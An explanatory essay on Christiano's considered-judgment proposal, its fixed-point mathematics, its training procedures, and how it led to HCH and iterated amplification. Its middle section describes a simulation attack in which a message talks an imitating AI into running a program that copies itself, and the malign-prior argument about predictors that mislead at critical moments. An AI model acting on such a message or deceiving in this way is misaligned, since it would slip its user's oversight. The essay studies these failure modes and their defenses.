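# Paul Christiano's "Implementing our considered judgment": building a machine that answers as we would on reflection

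## What did Christiano mean by "considered judgment"?

In his blog post *Implementing our considered judgment*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked how someone with a very powerful prediction algorithm could use it to build a machine that does what they want. His answer uses a function J, which immediately returns the "right" answer to any question. The machine computes J("What should the machine do?") and does what the answer says. Christiano thought that would be good enough. He would also accept very good answers instead of the best ones, because a machine much more productive than any combination of humans could design a better successor.

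The meaning of "right" here is far from clear, and Christiano proposes "considered judgment" as an answer. Roughly, a person's considered judgment about a question is the answer they would give after working on it for a few days, if they could look up their own considered judgment about any other question while they worked. The definition deliberately refers to itself, and showing that anything satisfies it takes some mathematics.

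Christiano took a PhD in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast. He later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, and was at the Alignment Research Center when the podcast AXRP interviewed him in 2021. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want.) He wrote the post for *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which he published on Medium with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. His alignment writing later appeared on a site called AI Alignment. Neither the Alignment Forum's copy of the post nor Arbital's page of the same name is dated. The post may well be older than 2016, the year people often give, because Christiano wrote in *Humans consulting HCH* that he had already talked about many variants of the process. That post, which gave this family of ideas its usual name, is dated 29 January 2016.

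### Predictors, and goals that nobody can write down

The post's prediction algorithm, Predict, takes a sequence of observations and outputs a sample of what comes next. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of bits, then updates that prior on the bits so far and draws the next bit from the result. Given a long record of one person's questions and answers, followed by a new question, Predict should output an answer that person might plausibly give.

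A perfect imitation of someone's quick replies is only as good as those replies, and few people would want a powerful machine to act on them. Christiano therefore needed a better target for Predict.

The obvious alternative, writing down what the user values and having the machine pursue it, risks leaving out something the user cares about. Soares writes in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and the program might fit its makers' intentions poorly. Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe a machine looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators might approve of a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies, but disapprove of one to build large numbers of robotic laboratories that would run experiments quickly and badly damage the biosphere. The difference is easy to see, but "cure Parkinson's without doing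 anything drastic" is very hard to turn into a formula.

One response is to define the goal by reference to a process that would work it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for instance, what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano gave his own version in *Indirect decision theory*. He wrote that a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible world, could probably describe his preferences, but that it likely has no simple specification and he certainly did not know it. So he might define the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection."

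Christiano (2012) had already tried to make such a process exact. *A formalization of indirect normativity* describes a hypothetical person who decides what the AI should pursue. The construction starts from high-resolution data about a real human. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 21*, which summarize Bostrom's account of the idea, the simplest mathematical system that matches the data serves as a virtual human. This virtual human gets an imaginary computer of unlimited power, can make copies of himself, and can take as long as he likes. At the end he outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as large as possible. The AI never runs the whole computation, so it has to reason about what the result would be, much as a mathematician can know things about a number too large to write down.

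Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without any restrictions would not obviously bring about terrible consequences. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and he later acknowledged a basic worry that an AI might become able to acquire power without being able to reason about so abstract a definition. It is also odd to trust a person in circumstances no human has ever known, since somebody alone with an infinite computer for centuries could go mad or come to want quite different things.

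The later post still appeals to reflection, but the person reflecting is much more ordinary: the user, working at a real computer for a few days. The AI also acts on the answer to the question "What should I do?" rather than maximizing a number.

### The definition

Christiano first defines questions and answers as files on a particular computer, each at most one gigabyte. J is a function on that computer that reads a question file and immediately writes an answer file. The human can call J as often as they like but cannot look inside it.

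The human gets a question Q and a few days to answer it. They can do whatever they would normally do, such as write programs, run an experiment or talk to a friend, and they can also call J on any question that occurs to them. At the end, they write their answer in a file. Christiano holds the human and their surroundings fixed, so this answer, R[J](Q), depends only on Q and J.

R[J] is therefore a function from question files to answer files, like J, but a human has spent a few days on each answer with J's help. Christiano regards R[J] as an improved version of J, "in some sense" at least as good, because a human who has nothing to add can always ask J the original question and copy out the result. People can also compute R[J] if they can compute J, by giving the human a few days. Nobody could have computed the 2012 proposal this way. The training procedure depends on people being able to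 compute R[J], because Predict learns to predict the human's eventual answers.

J reflects the human's considered judgment when

J = R[J]

J already gives the answers the human would give after a few days of work with access to J. Further reflection of this kind changes nothing, and Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium. In mathematical terms, J is a fixed point of R, an input that R returns unchanged.

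To show why this might help, he uses the question of how long a flight will take. The answer depends on the weather, congestion at the destination and the crew's competence. The crew's competence depends on that of each member, which in turn depends on many psychological considerations. A human with J can ask it about the crew and get the answer they would have reached after spending a few days on that question alone, during which they could have asked J about the pilot.

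No human in this setup thinks for longer than a few days. The depth comes from consulting J. If each task involves a hundred questions to J and the chains of questions run five levels down, the bottom level alone has ten billion tasks. At three days each, they would take more than 80 million years. None of that work has to be done, because J returns the conclusions at once. The human with the flight question has still had only three days in which to get tired or bored or change their mind about what matters. The drawback is that whatever they learn on one task reaches another only through the text of a question or an answer.

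### Why such a J always exists

An equation like J = R[J] may have no solution. Christiano says that this one always does if J is allowed to give random answers. He cites Brouwer's fixed-point theorem but leaves out the remaining steps of the proof, which are short.

A gigabyte is eight billion bits, so the number of possible files up to that size, N, is less than 2^8,000,000,001. N is enormous but finite. For each question Q, a randomized J returns each possible answer A with some probability, written J(A | Q). J can then be written as a table with N rows, one per question, and N columns, one per answer. No entry is negative, and each row adds up to 1.

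Each such table is a point in a space of N² dimensions. The set of these tables is convex, because the average of two such tables is another one. It is also compact, which here means bounded and containing its edges.

R turns one table into another. In a few days even a human with fast programs can call J only finitely many times. Take one possible record h of those calls, with questions q₁ to qₖ and answers a₁ to aₖ, each answer a fresh random draw from J. The probability that the work goes this way and ends with the human writing A is the probability that J returns those answers, multiplied by a factor w that depends on the human and their surroundings but not on J. Adding up over all possible records gives

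R[J](A | Q) = Σₕ w(h, A, Q) × J(a₁ | q₁) × … × J(aₖ | qₖ)

This is a polynomial in the entries of J's table, so it is continuous, meaning that a small change in J makes only a small change in R[J]. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous map from a compact convex set of this kind to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is a J with J = R[J]. Christiano's limits of one gigabyte and a few days matter here because they keep the table and the number of calls finite, respectively.

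A perverse human shows why J has to be random. Suppose that, faced with a certain yes/no question, this human asks J the same question and then writes down the opposite. If J always returned "yes", the human would always write "no", and the other way round, so no deterministic J can match. Now let J return "yes" with probability p. The human writes "yes" with probability 1 − p, and the two agree only if

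p = 1 − p, so p = 1/2

At one half, J perfectly predicts what this human will write, but it is useless as a guide to the question. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that there is only one or that any of them is good. That depends on how the human uses J.

### What a sensible human could do with J

Christiano was optimistic because he thought at least one good way of using J exists and that people could find it. His clearest example is chess. Suppose the human is asked whether white wins from some position with white to move. The human goes through white's legal moves and asks J whether white wins from each resulting position. If J returns "yes" for any of them, the human answers "yes". When it is black's turn, the human answers "yes" only if J returns "yes" for every legal move black could make. If the game is already over, the human looks at the board to see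 whether white won.

Positions in a game can repeat, so the answer about a position may end up depending on itself. Christiano says only that this is not hard to avoid. One way is to ask whether white can force checkmate within n more moves, counting moves by both sides. Each question about n moves then leads only to questions about n − 1 moves, so every chain of sub-questions ends. Questions with this property are called well-founded.

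We can now prove by induction that J plays perfectly. With n = 0 moves to go, the human can see whether the position is checkmate, so R[J] is right, and since J = R[J], J is right too. If J is right about every position with n − 1 moves to go, the human gets correct information about every position one move later and draws the correct conclusion about positions with n moves to go. So R[J] is right about those positions, and therefore so is J. The human only needs to know the rules of chess and avoid mistakes, and never has to look more than one move ahead.

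Long computations work the same way. Suppose the full state of a computation C, plus the wording of the question, fits in a gigabyte. When asked for C's result, the human advances C by one step to C′, asks J for the result of C′, and copies the answer. If C halts after a trillion steps, the chain is a trillion questions long, and each human in it has done one step of arithmetic. The file size limits how much memory the computation can use, but the few days each human has don't limit how long it can run.

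Brute-force search is messier and probably more useful. To find the best plan for getting to the moon, the human splits the possible plans into two groups, asks J for the best plan in each, and compares the two winners. The split can be arbitrary, such as by the first letter of the proposal, or meaningful, such as by energy source. Twenty rounds of halving are enough for a million plans. The human only has to tell reliably which of two plans is better, which is often much easier than thinking of a good one. They can search for flaws in an argument in the same way.

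The human can also use J to search for methods. Before starting on a question, they can ask J how best to approach it, how to weigh the evidence, or which considerations they have overlooked. Christiano suggests splitting the possible methodologies into two classes and comparing the best result from each, which allows a brute-force search over methods of brute-force search.

One further technique on his list in the Arbital copy makes direct use of the fixed point. After searching for the best X, the human asks J "What is the best X?", the very question they are working on, and keeps whichever candidate is better. Say that their own search finds the best X with a tiny probability e, and that J returns it with probability p. The human then ends up with it with probability e + (1 − e)p. At a fixed point this must equal p, so

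p = e + (1 − e)p, which gives ep = e and therefore p = 1

A one-in-a-million chance of finding the best X has become a certainty, provided the human always recognizes the better candidate. Christiano calls this approach dangerous, and the algebra suggests why. If the human actually picks the more persuasive candidate each time, the same process finds the most persuasive X.

Christiano's larger hopes went beyond chess and long computations. He expected that a human with J, if asked which physical theory best explains our observations, could give an answer as good as contemporary physics by considering all possible theories and thinking through each consideration in unlimited detail. Answers in chess and long computations can be proved, but a physical theory can't be, so this expectation depends on how well people can compare theories and notice their own mistakes.

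## How would a predictor learn to give these answers?

The equation J = R[J] doesn't give a method for computing J, and J's table has far too many entries for a brute-force search. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano instead proposed getting J by training Predict on answers that a human occasionally works out.

This requires Predict to make reasonable predictions about itself, because the human's answers depend on J's answers, which come from Predict. Christiano didn't think this leads to paradox. If someone asks Predict what Predict won't predict, it can give every possibility equal probability, much as J returned "yes" half the time to the perverse human. He also assumed a source of random numbers that Predict can't anticipate.

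### The first procedure

The machine keeps a log, L, of questions and answers. At the start the log is already long enough for Predict to have a good model of the world. J is then

J(Q) = Predict(L + Q)

where + means adding Q to the end of the log, so J's answer is Predict's guess at the next entry.

Suppose the user asks Q₀. With probability 99%, the machine makes this single call to Predict and returns the result. With probability 1%, it runs a training episode:

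1. The machine computes J(Q₀).
2. It generates a random question Q.
3. The human works on Q for a few days, calling J as often as they like, and writes an answer, R[J](Q).
4. The machine adds Q and R[J](Q) to the log.

The human works on the random question, not the user's. The log doesn't change during step 3, so the human consults the same J throughout. The human's calls to J don't start further episodes. If each did so with probability 1%, a human who made a hundred calls would start one more episode on average, the human in that episode would start another, and the expected amount of work would be infinite. Without these further episodes, three days of work in 1% of cases averages about 43 minutes per user question. Christiano thought that similar tricks could lower this further.

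Suppose Predict is perfect. Every question Q that enters the log is followed by R[J](Q), so a perfect predictor given L + Q will output R[J](Q), with the right probabilities if the human's answer is partly random. J(Q) is defined as Predict's output on L + Q, so J(Q) = R[J](Q) for every Q, and J gives the human's considered judgment. Nobody has to search for the fixed point, because a Predict that wasn't at one would be making wrong predictions. If R has several fixed points, perfect prediction doesn't determine which one we get.

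Christiano also suggested adding sensor readings to the log over time, because the human's answers may depend on recent events that Predict would otherwise have no information about.

### Why random questions don't work

Real predictors make mistakes, and this procedure does very little to correct mistakes about meaningful questions. A file chosen at random is almost certainly meaningless. Even if 2^50,000 of the files that are 100,000 bits long were meaningful questions, a random file of that length would be one of them with probability 2^−50,000, so none would ever turn up in training. Predict could be wrong about every real question and still have an excellent record, because it might have learned only how a person responds to noise. As Christiano puts it, a machine that answers 99.999% of random questions correctly needn't do anything useful.

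Predict might still do well on real questions by generalizing from the rest of the log. But if it didn't, nothing in training would show the failure.

Even a perfect predictor wouldn't solve the whole problem, because J(Q) predicts what the human would write if Q had come up at random. Christiano imagined someone flipping 100,000 coins and finding that they spell out a meaningful question about the methodology of science. This person may well conclude that something strange is going on, and their answer may depend on what they think is happening. Christiano hoped they would still behave sensibly, but he considered their behavior hard to predict and "essentially impossible to test."

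Christiano described this as closely linked to problems that Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, who took part in online discussions of these ideas, had raised with an earlier definition. That definition is presumably the 2012 proposal, whose virtual human is also in a situation that could hardly arise naturally. When that proposal was discussed on the forum LessWrong, he granted that a person who found an infinitely powerful computer would realize they were in a hypothetical situation. He added that this might change his views about the moral relevance of people in hypotheticals.

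Another worry in that discussion was that the AI might influence the definition of its own goal. The virtual human could think about what an AI would do if its goal were to get a large number from them, and this could affect the number they choose, even though the two never communicate.

A later LessWrong post, *An argument against indirect normativity*, mentions another argument, which Christiano agreed was serious. Its author withholds the details but connects it with "basilisks", the forum's name for ideas that expose whoever thinks them through to blackmail, possibly by an AI that doesn't exist yet. If the human can reason their way into being blackmailed, a good imitation of the human can too.

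### The second procedure

Christiano's repair was to have Predict supply the training questions. Before each entry, the machine now writes a flag in the log. A 0 means that a question and its answer follow, and a 1 means that only a question follows. J becomes

J(Q) = Predict(L + [0] + Q)

while Predict(L + [1]) outputs a question of the sort that usually comes after a 1. The machine still makes a single call to Predict 99% of the time. The training episodes change:

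1. The machine computes J(Q₀).
2. It draws a training question Q from Predict(L + [1]).
3. The human works on Q with J's help and writes R[J](Q).
4. The machine picks a question Q* at random from those that J answered in steps 1 and 3.
5. With probability 1/2, it adds [0], Q and R[J](Q) to the log. Otherwise it adds [1] and Q*.

Entries that begin with a 1 teach Predict which questions people ask J, and entries that begin with a 0 teach it how the human answers. If Predict predicts the questions well, the training questions will have the same distribution as Q*, so Predict will get the most practice on the most common kinds of question. The human also has much less reason to suspect a trick, since the question looks like one that somebody would ask.

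Suppose the user asks 10,000 questions. About 9,900 of them lead only to a single call to Predict. The other 100 or so start episodes, which take about 300 days of human work at three days each. Roughly 50 of these episodes add a question and the human's answer to the log. The other 50 add only a question, and the human's answers from these episodes never enter the log.

Christiano says that Predict now trains on "exactly the same distribution" of questions that J has to answer. This is true of the questions J answers during episodes, but not of all its questions. If the human makes 100 calls per episode, J gets about 10,000 questions from the user and as many from the human. But the user's question is only one of 101 candidates for Q*, so training will mostly be on the human's sub-questions. An easy fix in this example would be for the machine to choose Q₀ as Q* half of the time.

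### Rare questions and long chains

Training on the right distribution keeps the average error low, but J could still get important questions wrong. Suppose one in 10,000 training questions is of a particular kind, such as whether to carry out some irreversible plan. If J got all of these wrong, its average error would rise by only a hundredth of a percentage point. At 50 recorded answers per 10,000 user questions, the log would gain a human answer to such a question about once every two million user questions. In the meantime, Predict would have to work out the answer from its experience with other questions.

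Small errors also add up. Suppose that a conclusion depends on 1,000 calls to J, that each call has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, and that one mistake is enough to spoil the conclusion. The chance of no mistakes is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. To have a 90% chance of no mistakes, J would need an error rate of about 0.01% per call. The proof that J plays perfect chess avoided this problem by assuming that J equals R[J] exactly. The long computations are especially fragile, because each human in the chain copies the next one's answer. For a computation with a trillion steps, an error rate of one in a trillion leaves only a 37% chance of the right result.

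Most reasoning can tolerate more error than this. People can ask J the same question in several ways and compare the answers. This helps to the extent that the mistakes are independent, but a single predictor with a single log will probably make some of the same mistakes each time.

### Predictions about simulations

Someone might also deliberately make a predictor fail. Christiano describes such an attack in *Of simulations and inductive definitions*. He considers an AI system, A, that predicts what its user would do and then does it. In 1% of cases, the user makes the decision directly. A seems quite safe, because it won't do anything the user wouldn't do.

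A sees a message with instructions to run a program, P, which would create N copies of A, each starting from A's current state. Whenever one of these copies would have contacted the human, another program would decide instead, and it would respond to the message by running P. According to the message, there is also a small probability, ε, that the same attack has already succeeded and P is already running.

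The real user would throw the message away. But if P is running, almost every copy of A that sees this message is inside P, where the "human" does run P. A therefore has to estimate how likely it is to be one of those copies. If A runs P with probability p, the probability that the copies exist is

q = ε + p − εp

A then expects qN copies of itself inside simulations and one outside. If it treats itself as equally likely to be any of them, it will predict that the "human" runs P, and do so itself, with probability

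p = qN / (qN + 1)

Let ε be one in a million and N ten million. Suppose A first assumes that it won't run P. Then q is one in a million, qN is 10, and the formula gives p = 10/11. But if p is 10/11, q is much larger than A assumed, and putting the new value back into the formula brings p very close to 1. Christiano also considers a second way of counting, which gives exactly 10/11 in this case. Either way, A will probably follow the message's instructions, even though the threat had only a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

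Christiano offers several defenses. A could ignore the possibility of simulations, as a person who found the message ridiculous would, and developers could try to train it to do so. For example, they could teach A to expect that it is running on a particular "real" computer. He thought this defense was weak, since an attacker could simulate the whole training process, including the real computer.

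Christiano had more hope for a watchdog, a second system that calls the human if it estimates even a one-in-a-million chance that they would judge an action to be a critical failure. It would make the call even if it estimated that it was almost certainly in a simulation. A watchdog would also help with rare, important questions, because how often the human saw them would no longer depend only on how often they came up. But he wasn't sure that a watchdog could be cautious enough without costing too much.

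The defenses he found most promising depend on understanding how an AI system reasons. With that understanding, developers could build one that keeps imitating the human even though it knows it may have simulated copies. He saw no way to reliably rule the problem out, though he thought people in the future probably could. He would have been surprised if the problem turned out to be central to controlling AI.

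The later debate is about the prior that a predictor starts from. A standard choice in theory is the universal distribution, which gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can describe, halving the weight for each additional bit. Christiano argued that this distribution may be "malign" because some short programs might describe universes whose inhabitants want to influence decisions in other universes. These inhabitants could simulate everything a predictor elsewhere has observed, up to some important decision, and then choose what it sees next. The hypothesis that the predictor is in such a simulation fits all the past data as well as the truth does.

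*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, written by a former skeptic, explains how the simulators' hypothesis could get as much weight as the true one. The true hypothesis has to specify the laws of physics and also which part of the universe the data comes from. Specifying that part takes a lot of information, since the universal distribution doesn't favor data from a robot's sensors over data from the inside of a star. The simulators only care about decision makers, so their hypothesis can leave out much of this information. It's unclear whether this saves more information than it takes to describe the simulators' own universe.

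The post lists other conditions for the simulators to succeed. Their universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must care very much about universes they can't reach. Their hypothesis also loses weight over time, as important moments pass and nobody intervenes. The author guesses that the universal distribution isn't malign in practice.

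In the comments, one reader pointed out that if the predictor's programs are limited in length and running time, its total error still exceeds that of any efficient program it considers by only a limited amount. Another replied that this doesn't protect against a hypothesis with goals of its own, which could predict correctly until a mistake would be most useful to it. The limit restricts the total error but not which predictions are wrong, and a low average error has the same problem.

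*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* makes the case without the universal distribution. In its example, humanity must either go to war with some aliens or give in to them, and it asks an honest oracle which choice its president will approve of ten years later. War would go well, but the oracle concludes that it is probably in one of many simulations of this moment, and that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens'. The simulators would show the oracle an approving president if humanity gave in, so the oracle predicts approval for giving in.

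The post attributes the problem mainly to asking for a probability at all. Because a choice matters far more in the real world than in a simulation that takes little compute, the humans should have weighted the possibilities by how much depended on them. Predict has the same flaw, because it outputs whatever is likely to come next in the log, however little depends on it. The author admits that this probably doesn't matter in practice yet. Christiano himself thinks the malign-prior argument might be correct for the advanced systems people will actually build, but he doesn't consider that likely. Still, the argument is a reason not to treat a long record of good predictions as proof that the next important one will be good.

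### Can a predictor imitate someone who is learning?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a different objection in March 2026. He argued that today's imitation learners can't reproduce the way people change as they learn. His argument was about transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Training adjusts a transformer's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, but the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model.

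Byrnes's example is a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, starting from nothing and improving over a million steps. Suppose a transformer learns to imitate this program by watching it improve, and we then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play another ten million moves. Byrnes thinks it would not keep getting better and find strategies that it never saw the program use. The program improved by repeatedly changing its own weights, and the transformer would have to imitate all of those changes without changing its own. He says the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it.

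He makes an exception for an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which could consider every possible program, including the learning algorithm itself. So the objection applies to the machines that might be used in place of Predict, not to Predict as Christiano first assumed it.

It's less clear how much of a problem this would be for J. Byrnes accepts that a language model may reproduce what people learn in a minute, but denies that it could reproduce a hundred years of isolated research. Christiano's human has a few days, and Predict only has to get their final answer right, not the steps. If the human spends those days combining ideas that Predict has already seen, Byrnes's argument has little force. But new ideas can reach the human only as text from J, and the human may need those days to learn a subject that didn't exist when Predict was trained.

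For that case, Byrnes imagines training a language model on data with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that the books don't answer directly, though nobody has tried this.

Several readers disagreed with Byrnes. One argued that a model can write notes and explanations for itself as it works and then build on them, so it isn't limited to what it can compute in a single pass through the network. Byrnes answered that the notes are like more pages of a textbook, which the model still has to make sense of with the same fixed weights. Others thought the limit applied to transformers and not to imitation itself, since a network with a large enough changing internal state could in principle imitate a learning process. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle but didn't expect it to work in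 practice. One reader reported a small experiment with a network of this kind. It learned to imitate a simple method for choosing between slot machines over 50 steps, and then went on learning successfully up to step 100. This is some evidence that a model can pick up a learning rule through imitation, though the rule in this experiment was very simple.

Another reader pointed out that, ten years earlier, the same reasoning might have ruled out imitating an expert programmer for eight hours. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks without learning anything new.

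In 2018, Owain Evans and colleagues tried a small version of the prediction problem. They collected about 25,000 probability judgments that people had made under different time limits. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgments* gives the limits as 20, 60 and 320 seconds. In one task, people judged political statements, such as a claim about how many defense votes a senator had skipped. The other task used Fermi problems, which call for rough estimates of quantities. The team wanted to collect many quick judgments, which are easy to collect, and only a few slow ones, then use the quick ones to help predict the slow ones. They tried neural networks, statistical models and the methods that recommendation systems use to guess one person's ratings from other people's.

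The researchers aimed for calibrated predictions, where statements given a probability of 70% turn out true about 70% of the time, and didn't expect them to be highly accurate. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, by Ought, the research organization that worked on the project, explains that a trustworthy system should detect when a situation is unlike any it has encountered before, and then act cautiously or ask a human.

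These slow judgments took about five minutes, not several days, and the people making them couldn't consult the predictor. The study therefore tested prediction of somewhat slower thinking, not Christiano's procedure. Language models have since become far more capable, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Predict would also have to match what one particular person would conclude, including on questions whose answers can't be checked.

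## How did the idea become HCH and iterated amplification?

In January 2016 Christiano gave these ideas a simpler description and a name in *Humans consulting HCH*. He imagines a person called Hugh who has a machine that answers each question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

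If we call the machine M, then Hugh's answer to Q with M's help is R[M](Q). The definition of HCH requires that M(Q) = R[M](Q) for every Q, which is the same equation as J = R[J]. HCH leaves out the gigabyte files and the few days of work. One commenter pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of human and time limit. If the limit is a few days, the scheme is considered judgment again.

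The endless line of copies and the equation aren't equivalent when questions loop. If Hugh is the perverse human from earlier, each copy waits for the next one's answer, so none ever writes an answer, but the equation still has its solution of one half. Christiano agreed in the comments that if the questions aren't well-founded, HCH isn't uniquely defined even for a given human.

Christiano called HCH "our best way to precisely specify 'a human's enlightened judgment'", though he thought it had plenty of problems. The phrase "enlightened judgment" is one of the few direct links to *Implementing our considered judgment*, where he used it for the earlier definition that Dai and Slepnev had criticized. He said he had already discussed "many variants" of HCH but never listed them. It is fairly safe to infer that J was one of them, because the equation is the same.

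### Versions that someone could build

Nobody can build a perfect imitation of Hugh, so Christiano defined three versions that use real components. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. If P is Predict, HCHᴾ is the J that the training procedures compute.

The second version, max-HCH, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get high scores. A human evaluates the program's outputs with max-HCH's help, and the program looks for the output that gets the best evaluation. In the third version, a market predicts what a human will say after the human consults the market's own predictions.

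None of these can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH could probably match its learner, but the other two probably couldn't match the predictor and market inside them. One possible reason is that a learner can find outputs that a human would recognize as good but could never have written. It can also find outputs that only look good. Christiano thought a more guarded human would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

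He also warned that HCHᴾ is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH. Suppose P always underestimates the delays at a certain airport. A human who asks P about them gets a figure that is too low and writes down a flight time that is too short. HCHᴾ should output this short time, because it's what the human will write. A prediction of HCH should instead be the time the human would give after consulting a perfect copy of themselves who had worked on the airport question.

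The second target is better, but nobody can observe HCH, so developers have no answers to train on. For the first target, they can give a human access to P and wait for an answer. Christiano makes the same point about reinforcement learning in Arbital's copy of the HCH post. A learner that maximized the score HCH itself would give seems much more likely to choose good actions than max-HCH, but nobody can supply those scores.

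### Strong HCH

In basic HCH, as with J, each copy of the human knows nothing about the work so far except what is in the question. Christiano later proposed "strong HCH", which lets the copies hold conversations. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains how this works. When the human sends a message to another copy, they get back a reply and a pointer, a short label for the copy's new state of mind. They can use the pointer to ask a follow-up question, or return to an earlier pointer and take the conversation in another direction. They can also pass pointers to other copies.

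Someone working on the flight question could ask a copy to study the crew, then ask what would change if the pilot fell ill. The copy would remember what it had learned about the crew. Formally, J takes a question and returns an answer, whereas a copy in strong HCH takes a state and a message and returns a reply and a new state.

Real people can't do this, because nobody can save a person's state of mind and restart it several times. Ought suggests giving the written record of the conversation to a new worker, which loses whatever the first worker didn't write down. The same page describes pointers to data, which let a person work on a list of a million items without reading all of it. In later discussions, Christiano usually used "HCH" to mean the strong version.

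### Starting with a weak assistant

J needs an excellent predictor from the start. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes how to start with something much weaker. Its approval-directed agent, Arthur, takes the actions that his overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly. This works best when Hugh is very smart, so the problem is where to find a smart overseer.

The proposed answer is that a weak agent who thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself. That agent can then oversee one slightly smarter still, until the technology, rather than the overseer, limits how smart the agents can be. Hugh, the overseer, can consult Arthur, the agent, while evaluating one of Arthur's actions. Hugh also oversees Arthur's advice, again with Arthur's help, and so on.

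Training can be quite simple. When Arthur proposes an action, the developers sometimes ask Hugh to rate it, at random, and they use these ratings to train a model of Hugh's judgments. This resembles the 1% of cases in which J's human does the work. At first Arthur isn't much help to Hugh. As Arthur learns, the two together become a smarter overseer, which provides Arthur's later training data.

In November 2018, Christiano republished the HCH post directly after this one in a series called *Iterated Amplification*, so he connected the three ideas himself.

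### The algorithm

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) has a compact definition. Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. In the most straightforward form of iterated amplification, developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M):

1. Start with a weak model, M₀.
2. Let a human answer questions with M₀'s help, and record the answers. This is amplification.
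3. Train a model, M₁, to give those answers directly. This is distillation.
4. Repeat from step 2 with M₁ in place of M₀.

Amp(M) plays the part of R[M], the human who can call J. Distillation corresponds to training Predict on the log. If distillation were perfect, each round would give

Mₙ₊₁ = R[Mₙ]

and if the models eventually stopped changing, the last one would satisfy M = R[M], which is the equation for considered judgment.

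For well-founded questions, we can work out how many rounds this takes. In the chess example, M₁ is right about positions with no moves left, M₂ is also right about those with one move left, and in general Mₖ is right whenever at most k − 1 moves remain. Each round extends the chain of reasoning by one step, even if M₀ is useless.

Questions that loop are harder. If M₀ answers "yes" to the perverse human's question with probability p, then M₁ does so with probability 1 − p, M₂ with probability p again, and so on. There is a fixed point at one half, but repeated rounds never reach it unless p starts there. In this case, moving each model only part of the way toward the new answers would make the probability settle at one half.

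Besides starting with a weak model, iterated amplification usually involves much shorter tasks. Ought gives its human workers 15 minutes each, not a few days. Iterated amplification also doesn't need a nearly perfect predictor, but it does need the human and several copies of the model to do better together than one copy alone, and distillation to preserve enough of that improvement for the next round.

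At the end of *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano was already optimistic about "scaling down" to predictors that are significantly worse than humans. Iterated amplification looks like a way of doing that, but he doesn't describe it in that post. The step-by-step match between the two comes from comparing their structures, not from a history that he gives.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the method at OpenAI on five small computing problems. They wanted a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge, such as designing a transit system. A person would split a question into sub-questions, have copies of the model, X, answer them, and combine the answers.

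To save human work, they also trained a second model, H′, to imitate how the human splits questions and combines answers. H′ and X together then produced most of the training answers for X. H′'s task is much easier than Predict's, because H′ only has to learn one step at a time.

No human took part in the experiments. A hand-written program split the questions and combined the answers, and OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that using real people would have introduced complications. The program could also get correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where a single shuffle moves an item. The researchers counted how often they had to call it:

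| Problem | What X had to answer | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffling | Where does an item end up after up to 63 identical shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | 6,000 |
| Connected points | What label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another in a network of 64 points? | 24,000 |
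| Wildcard sums | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

The shuffling problem shows how the method builds from easier questions to harder ones. To find where an item ends up after 40 shuffles, the program queries X for its position after 20, then for where an item starting from that position would be after 20 more. X first learns to answer for two or three shuffles, which the program can work out without X. The program can then use X to work out the answers for four to seven shuffles, and so on up to 63.

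Christiano and colleagues compared iterated amplification with supervised learning, in which the model trains on correct answers to the full questions. Iterated amplification solved all five problems with at worst a modest slowdown, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples, versus the thousands of calls in the table. The aim was only to match supervised learning while using less information.

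Small errors also built up, as they would for J. The program needed several correct answers from X at once, so the two together were slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X was on the level below. X was then less accurate than the combination it was learning to imitate.

The method for the shortest-path problem is surprisingly close to the one in the original post. To find the first step on the path from x to y, the program asks X that same question. It gets a second candidate by asking again or by picking a random neighbor of x, and if both are valid steps, it keeps the one that seems closer to the destination. J's human uses the same trick when asking "What is the best X?" while working on that question. The trick worked for shortest paths, although the chain of questions can loop. But the program could check directly whether two points were neighbors, and people can't usually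 check steps in an argument so easily.

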